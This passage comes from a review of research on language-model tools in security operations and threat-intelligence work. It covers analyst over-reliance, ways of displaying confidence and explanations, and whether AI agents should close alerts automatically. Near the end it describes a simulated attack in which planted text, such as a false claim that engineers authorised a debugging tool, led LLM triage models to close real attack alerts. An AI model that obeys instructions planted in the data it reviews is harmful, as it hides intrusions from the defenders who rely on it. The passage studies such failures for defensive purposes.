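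The gap is clearest for safeguards. Nearly all the participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* recommended giving language models relevant documents to base their answers on, but only one said they had done it. Most insisted that people should verify the output, but a few admitted that they didn't always do so. More may have skipped checks without saying so, because few professionals want to admit this to a researcher. One manager described how people could gradually stop checking, as they skip one review because the tool has been working well, and then another.

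### Accuracy in everyday work

These studies provide almost no evidence about the effect on accuracy. The university SOC had very complete records of what the Companion wrote, what the analyst kept and what the analyst concluded, but even there the researchers had no independent verdict for each ticket. If an analyst and the Companion both called a real attack harmless, the study would record it as agreement.

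The numbers are also too small to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose outside experts had reviewed the 38 "benign" verdicts and confirmed them all. A tool that was wrong on 7.6% of such verdicts would still have about a 5% chance of getting 38 in a row right:

(1 − 0.076)³⁸ ≈ 0.05

A tool that missed one attack in every 500 "benign" verdicts would have about a 93% chance of making no mistakes in 38 verdicts. In a SOC that handles thousands of alerts, that error rate could matter a great deal. The calculation assumes that the 38 tickets were a random sample, but analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion and may have avoided unusual ones.

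Researchers would need a comparison group to show what the tool added. The tickets analysts handled by hand don't provide one, because they may have been harder or arrived when less experienced people were on duty. Banstola and colleagues say that controlled experiments weren't feasible in the SOC, and suggest that independent analysts could redo some of the tickets. Those analysts would have to work without seeing the Companion's draft, because otherwise they might simply agree with it too.

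For CTI, a team could do the same with a random sample of finished reports. Analysts who hadn't seen the tool's identifications or confidence figures would read the original text and record their own identifications. Where the two records differed, a third person could check the sources. This would show how many errors ordinary review had missed, including techniques that neither the tool nor the first analyst had noticed. It wouldn't show whether the confidence figure had caused any of them, unless some analysts had done the original work with the figure hidden.

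## Design options for showing confidence and explanations

Suppose a report describes an intrusion at a shipping company. It doesn't name the attacker, but it mentions that the malware contacted ledger-sync.example, a domain that Copper Heron has used. A tool attributes the intrusion to Copper Heron with 85% confidence. A designer could present this result in several ways.

| Option | What the analyst sees |
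|---|---|
| Bare figure | "Copper Heron: 85%" |
| Queue order only | The report in 12th place out of 40, with no figure |
| Figure with a rationale on request | "Copper Heron: 85%" and a "Why?" button, which opens "The malware contacted ledger-sync.example. Copper Heron has used this domain. It probably carried out the attack." |
| Source evidence | The sentence about the domain, beside the older report that linked it to Copper Heron |
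| Counterfactual | "Without the sentence about ledger-sync.example, confidence would be 40%." |
| Counter-evidence and blind spots | "The domain's registration lapsed in January, so someone else may own it. The tool has read only three reports on Copper Heron." |
| Analyst's judgement first | "Who carried out this attack, and how sure are you?", followed by the tool's answer |
| Adapted display | Source evidence for a new analyst, or the figure and counterfactual for an experienced one |

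No published study seems to have compared these options on threat reports. The arguments for each come from studies of other tasks, or from reasoning about what an analyst could do with the information.

### A bare figure or a place in the queue

A confidence score shown on its own, such as "85%", takes almost no time to read. But it is useful only if the team knows how often the tool is right when it shows that score, and it gives the analyst nothing to check.

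*Engaging with AI* (2025) offers some support for showing the AI's confidence. Participants first got AI advice alone, then advice with the AI's confidence level. In the second stage, they relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Practice could explain some of this improvement, although a group that got human feedback instead of confidence levels hardly changed between stages. Participants still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

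A tool can instead use the 85% to set the report's place in the queue without showing analysts the figure. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the shorter queue accounted for most of the gain in speed, and Qian's tests on threat reports also support using confidence for ordering. The designer has to choose the order to suit the analysts' goal. If they are looking for the tool's mistakes, the least confident attributions should come first, which would put the Copper Heron attribution fairly late. It should come early if they want to publish solid findings quickly.

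The order can still influence analysts, who may skim the later reports once they work out that doubtful ones come first. In Microsoft's trial, the group that saw only the order didn't know that an AI had produced it, but a real team would soon find out. Moving a few randomly chosen reports up from the bottom of the queue would give analysts a reason to keep reading carefully, and would show how many errors remain in the low-ranked reports.

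### Rationales and source evidence

Rajhans's participants were most accurate with the combined display, which showed a rationale when they clicked, though the experiment was too small to show why. Analysts at Sandia rarely opened explanations that were in a separate program, so a "Why?" button should at least be next to the name.

The main danger of explanations is that a fluent one can persuade people whether or not it is right. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI tool at 7.3 on average without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The study interprets this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. However, trusting a tool more than yourself is a mistake only if the tool is less accurate, so the ratings alone can't show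 that the trust was misplaced. They do suggest that explanations can greatly increase trust.

Splitting the rationale into steps may make its gaps easier to see. To blame Copper Heron, an analyst has to accept that the malware contacted the domain, that Copper Heron once used it, and that Copper Heron still controlled it during the attack. The tool's rationale omits the last step. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing intermediate steps could help with difficult tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, if people considered them. People also became less confident after checking the advice. But seeing the steps may have led some to rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

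Source evidence lets the analyst check the attribution without redoing it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less when checking its advice took less effort than doing the task themselves. An analyst can read two sentences about a domain in seconds, while a fresh attribution could take days. Analysts at the university SOC also used their AI companion much more after it began attaching screenshots of its sources.

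*From Sandbox to Enforcement* describes a threat-intelligence tool in which a language model summarises the evidence about a malware sample and must cite an item of that evidence for each statement. Software then deletes statements that cite nonexistent evidence and marks those without citations as unsupported. Of 437 statements, 121 had valid citations, 263 had none, and 53 cited evidence that didn't exist.

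After the deletions, about two-thirds of the remaining statements carried the "unsupported" mark. An analyst who sees the mark that often may stop noticing it. The model did much better on the 11 samples with the most evidence, citing valid evidence for 79% of its statements. But the software checks only that the evidence exists, not that it supports the statement. It would accept a citation to the sentence about ledger-sync.example even if Copper Heron had given up the domain.

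The same system replaces percentages with statuses that determine how each item is handled. "Corroborated" items are eligible for automatic blocking, "attested" ones go to an analyst, and "observed" ones serve only as background. Under a similar rule, the Copper Heron attribution would go to an analyst unless an independent source had confirmed it, even if the tool's confidence rose to 99%.

Corroboration can also be weaker than it sounds. Of the 48 corroborated objects in the test, 34 were file hashes found in MalwareBazaar, the database that had supplied the samples, so only the other 14 had independent support.

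### Counterfactuals, counter-evidence and blind spots

A counterfactual could show the analyst that the attribution depends mostly on one sentence, which is then the obvious thing to check. Counterfactuals did well in Rajhans's experiment but took the most time and effort.

A counterfactual describes the tool's behavior, so learning that confidence would drop to 40% without a particular sentence doesn't help the analyst find out who controlled the domain. A language model could also invent the 40%. The developer can get a real figure by deleting the sentence and running the tool again. Doing this for every identification in a report would be slow, but it would be reasonable for an important one, such as the attacker's name.

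Counter-evidence gives the analyst a reason to doubt the attribution. For example, if the domain's registration lapsed in January, the analyst can look up who registered it next. A stated blind spot, such as the tool having processed only three reports on Copper Heron, is a reason to doubt the tool. Rajhans recommends showing both but did not test them.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* offers some evidence on how software should look for counter-evidence. It tested AI agents that reviewed their own verdicts on alerts, and the reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

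The same researchers built a system called AIDA, which assigns the challenge to a separate agent. This agent sees the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the reasoning behind it. A final agent then decides. It overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts, all correctly. The challenger had rated its objection at 0.8 or higher in those 31 cases and at 0.2 or lower in the other 1,216.

However, removing the challenger made little difference in a smaller test (F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.946), so its objections may not have been necessary. Having a separate process look for evidence against Copper Heron still seems better than asking the same model whether it is sure.

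Analysts also have to pay attention to the result, and they will probably learn to skip a standard warning that appears under every identification. At the university SOC, analysts sometimes deleted the tool's stated uncertainty. A specific fact they can look up, such as the lapsed registration, is more likely to be useful.

### Asking for the analyst's judgement first

The tool can show its output only after the analyst has read the report and recorded an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often didn't change their opinion after seeing the summary.

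But analysts who commit to an answer may then ignore the tool when it is correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* analyzes 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with the AI. The odds that they would adopt its answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. At that rate, someone who would switch 60% of the time at one confidence level would switch 47% of the time one point higher and 34% of the time two points higher.

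The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so this wasn't only because surer people had better answers. Asking first may therefore make confident analysts more likely to keep their answers, whether they are right or wrong.

It also saves much less time, because the analyst has to do the attribution unaided. A team could reserve this option for attributions it plans to publish, plus a random sample of others. The sample would also provide independent answers for checking the tool's accuracy.

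A simpler alternative is to show the analyst a question, such as "What shows that Copper Heron still controlled this domain?" In *Engaging with AI*, questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

### Adapting the display to experience

Rajhans recommends different explanations for different roles. Junior analysts would get a rationale first and a counterfactual if they needed more. Senior analysts would get a confidence figure with a counterfactual, then the raw features that influenced the tool. Incident commanders and executives would get a summary backed by a detailed record.

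The advice for junior analysts is odd because the same paper reports that novices trusted rationales too much. Source evidence might be a better starting point for them, though nobody has tested this in CTI.

A display could also adapt to how much the analyst trusts the tool. *Adjust for Trust* (Swaroop et al., 2025) set out to test whether people with high trust accept more wrong advice and people with low trust reject more right advice. If so, the tool could show more counter-evidence to analysts with high trust. However, high trust isn't a problem if the tool is reliable, so an analyst's record of accepting wrong identifications would be a better guide, provided the team knows which ones were wrong.

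Analysts can also adapt the tool themselves. Banstola and colleagues let analysts write their own instructions for the university SOC's AI companion, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. Some kept several versions and switched between them. This is a practical way to fit a tool to different habits, but an analyst could tell it to leave out counter-evidence. A team could let analysts change the layout while keeping warnings compulsory.

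### Rajhans's guidelines and the experiment

Rajhans turned the results of the experiment into seven guidelines and describes them as preliminary. The experiment tested two of them in part.

| Guideline | Did the experiment test it? |
|---|---|
| Show a little first and more on request | Partly. The combined display did this, but no display showed the bar and rationale together from the start. |
| Separate the confidence, the reason and the "what if" | No. No display is described as combining all three. |
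| Show uncertainty instead of "high risk" or "low risk" labels | No. Every confidence display used a continuous scale. |
| Let analysts manipulate explanations | Partly. Some counterfactuals had sliders, but there was no comparison with fixed ones. |
| Match the explanation to expertise and the importance of the task | No. Everyone used the same four displays. |
| Record which explanations analysts viewed | No. The researcher logged this, but didn't test whether logging helped. |
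| Aim for appropriate trust, with counter-evidence and blind spots | No. No display is described as including them. |

The guideline on uncertainty is the most surprising of these, because Rajhans writes that two-way labels led people to accept or reject advice too early, but deliberately left such labels out of the experiment. The guideline may well be right, but this experiment can't support it.

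### Displays based on the cost of errors

None of these options tells the analyst whether 85% is high enough to act on. That depends on what a mistake would cost.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is malicious, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and treating it as malicious has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The analyst should therefore treat it as malicious when

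*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 14 times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should review any item with more than a 1/15 (about 7%) chance of being malicious. An item shown as "90% harmless" has a 10% chance of being malicious, so it still needs review, but many people would probably close it. Labeling it "10% chance of an attack (review above 7%)" would give the same information and make the right decision much clearer.

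For attribution, by contrast, naming the wrong group can be worse than naming none. If it's 14 times as bad in a published report, the threshold is 14/15, or about 93%, so 85% isn't enough. But if the team only wants to search its own network for Copper Heron's tools, missing an intruder is probably the worse mistake, so 85% is plenty. The screen could show "Search for Copper Heron's tools, but don't publish the name yet."

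This works only if the figures are calibrated. If only half of the attributions the tool rated at 85% were correct, the search would still make sense, but a team that published everything rated above 80% would get half of those attributions wrong.

In January 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir proposed a display of this kind for alert triage. It shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on the formula. They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%.

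The simulation used two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. It compared the proposed rule with the default threshold of 50% and with the "misaligned" rule, which escalates only at an uncorrected 70% or above.

| Classifier and rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost (10 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, default | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
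| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, default | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed rule nearly eliminated misses, but false alarms rose by half or more. This result was almost certain, because the rule's threshold is designed to minimise the same cost used to evaluate it in the simulation, and the simulated analysts always follow the rule. The misaligned rule did not always do harm. With the random forest, it added only 109 misses and slightly reduced the total cost.

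The uncertainty label is also misleading near the escalation threshold of 9.1%. It marks probabilities of 45–55% as highly uncertain, while an alert at 9%, where the decision is closest, counts as having low uncertainty. An analyst could easily take that as a reason to close the alert. A safety rule escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold, but it has no effect because those alerts are all above it.

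Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a human study but not run it. It would involve 25 people with university training in cybersecurity and 15 practitioners. All 40 would judge the same alerts with no confidence figure, with a raw figure, and with the proposed display. Comparing the first two conditions would provide some of the evidence missing from CTI research. But the proposed display changes several things at once, so the study couldn't show whether any benefit came from the cost-based threshold.

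### Levels of autonomy

A tool with a threshold can also act on its own result. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The last column applies each level to the invented report.

| Level | Division of work in the SOC | Copper Heron example |
|---|---|---|
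| 0 | People do everything | The analyst reads the report unaided |
| 1 | The AI advises and people decide | The tool suggests Copper Heron |
| 2 | The AI prepares actions and people approve the critical ones | The tool drafts the record and waits for approval |
| 3 | The AI acts and people handle exceptions | The tool files routine records and asks about doubtful ones |
| 4 | The AI acts and people audit it | The tool files everything and the analyst checks samples |

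The framework also has a formula for autonomy:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the trust placed in the AI, each from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. When T is 1, autonomy is also 1, however risky the task is. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty.

Better explanations can therefore raise a tool's autonomy even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the weights in each formula are equal and add up to 1, complexity is 0.5 and risk is 0.9. Raising explainability from 0.1 to 1 would raise trust from, say, 0.6 to 0.9, and autonomy from 0.72 to 0.93, which would move the tool from Level 3 to Level 4. This is a poor rule for a field where people sometimes accept fluent explanations uncritically.

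### Whether the tool should close harmless cases

At Levels 2 and 3 of Mohsin and colleagues' framework, the AI starts to dismiss false alarms by itself while analysts stay involved. Microsoft's phishing agent goes further and closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so that analysts don't spend time on them.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono argues that people add little once they have seen the agent's verdict, because they often accept a verdict of "harmless" even when it is wrong. Reviewing every email the agent labels harmless therefore takes a lot of time and catches few of its mistakes.

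But the trial's results also support keeping the review and hiding the verdict. Suppose that reviewing an item costs 1, a missed attack costs 14, and analysts raise no false alarms. Review is then worthwhile if

*p* × (share of attacks the analyst catches) × 14 > 1

Analysts without the agent caught 83% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. At that rate, people should review anything with more than an 8.6% chance of being malicious. Informed analysts caught only 54%, which raises the threshold to 13.2%. The item shown as "90% harmless" would therefore be worth reviewing by someone who hadn't seen the verdict, but not by someone who had. (The order of the queue may explain part of the difference.)

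The strongest evidence against closing alerts automatically comes from Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. The study simulated a company, based on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure. Two of Google's Gemini models reviewed alerts and could close the ones they judged harmless. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 scored alerts that showed an attack, or about a third to a half.

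An analyst could still have found some of those attacks through other alerts, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left.

Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into text they controlled, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. With up to eight attempts per attack, a simulated attacker got the weaker model to close 56% of the cases it hadn't closed unprompted. The stronger model closed 17% within four attempts.

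The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Microsoft's agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, while Canale's models made many on harder cases. No analysts took part in the simulation, so it can't show how many of those attacks people would have missed. Whether to close cases automatically depends mainly on how many of the cases the tool labels harmless are actually attacks, which a team has to measure for its own tool.

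Canale also tested a compromise in which fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. The system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The model closed none of the other 25. On fresh simulated data, however, it closed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

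This kind of rule works only if the confidence figure is informative. Smaller models that Canale trained for the task gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because their training examples always used that figure. A rule that allows closure at 0.9 would have allowed it for every answer.

Automatic closure could be riskier in CTI. An attack on a network may raise several alerts, so missing one isn't always serious, but a threat report may mention a technique only once. If the tool leaves it out, nothing else will prompt the analyst to look for it.

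### More evidence before closure

AIDA, released in October 2026, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Its developers first tested five common ways of using a language model to investigate alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. The models often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. When no search returned any records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

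AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if its investigation is complete enough to justify closure. If important evidence is missing, the final agent can order another round of searches. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches and other tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which isn't a heavy load because 18% of the alerts were real attacks. Seven of the 1,017 alerts it closed, or 0.7%, were attacks. The published scores imply a rate of about 8% for the best of the five simpler methods. At a cost ratio of 14, the threshold is about 7%, so people should still check the alerts that the simpler method closes, but could leave the ones AIDA closes unchecked.

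That conclusion applies only to this collection of alerts. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed only three of those, but it missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which an attacker gained greater access to a system. In a second collection with more varied attacks, it missed only one of 20. No analysts took part, so AIDA's developers don't know whether its record of evidence and objections would help people spot the mistakes.

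Requiring people to review every alert isn't necessarily safer. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, built a mathematical model in which analysts review some of the alerts that an AI flags, while the rest trigger action automatically. In the model, moving from minimal to full review cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cut detection from 97.1% to 88.5%.

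The model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review, wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, and can only reject what the AI has flagged. More review therefore always removes some real attacks along with false alarms.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' model, misses and false alarms both change linearly with the amount of human review. If each miss and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, the best choice is therefore always full review or none, not the intermediate amount they conclude is best. At the 2% attack rate they assume, full review is better unless a miss is nearly 70 times as harmful as a false alarm, not counting the analysts' time. The model therefore supports human review more strongly than they suggest, but only for alerts that the AI has flagged as attacks.
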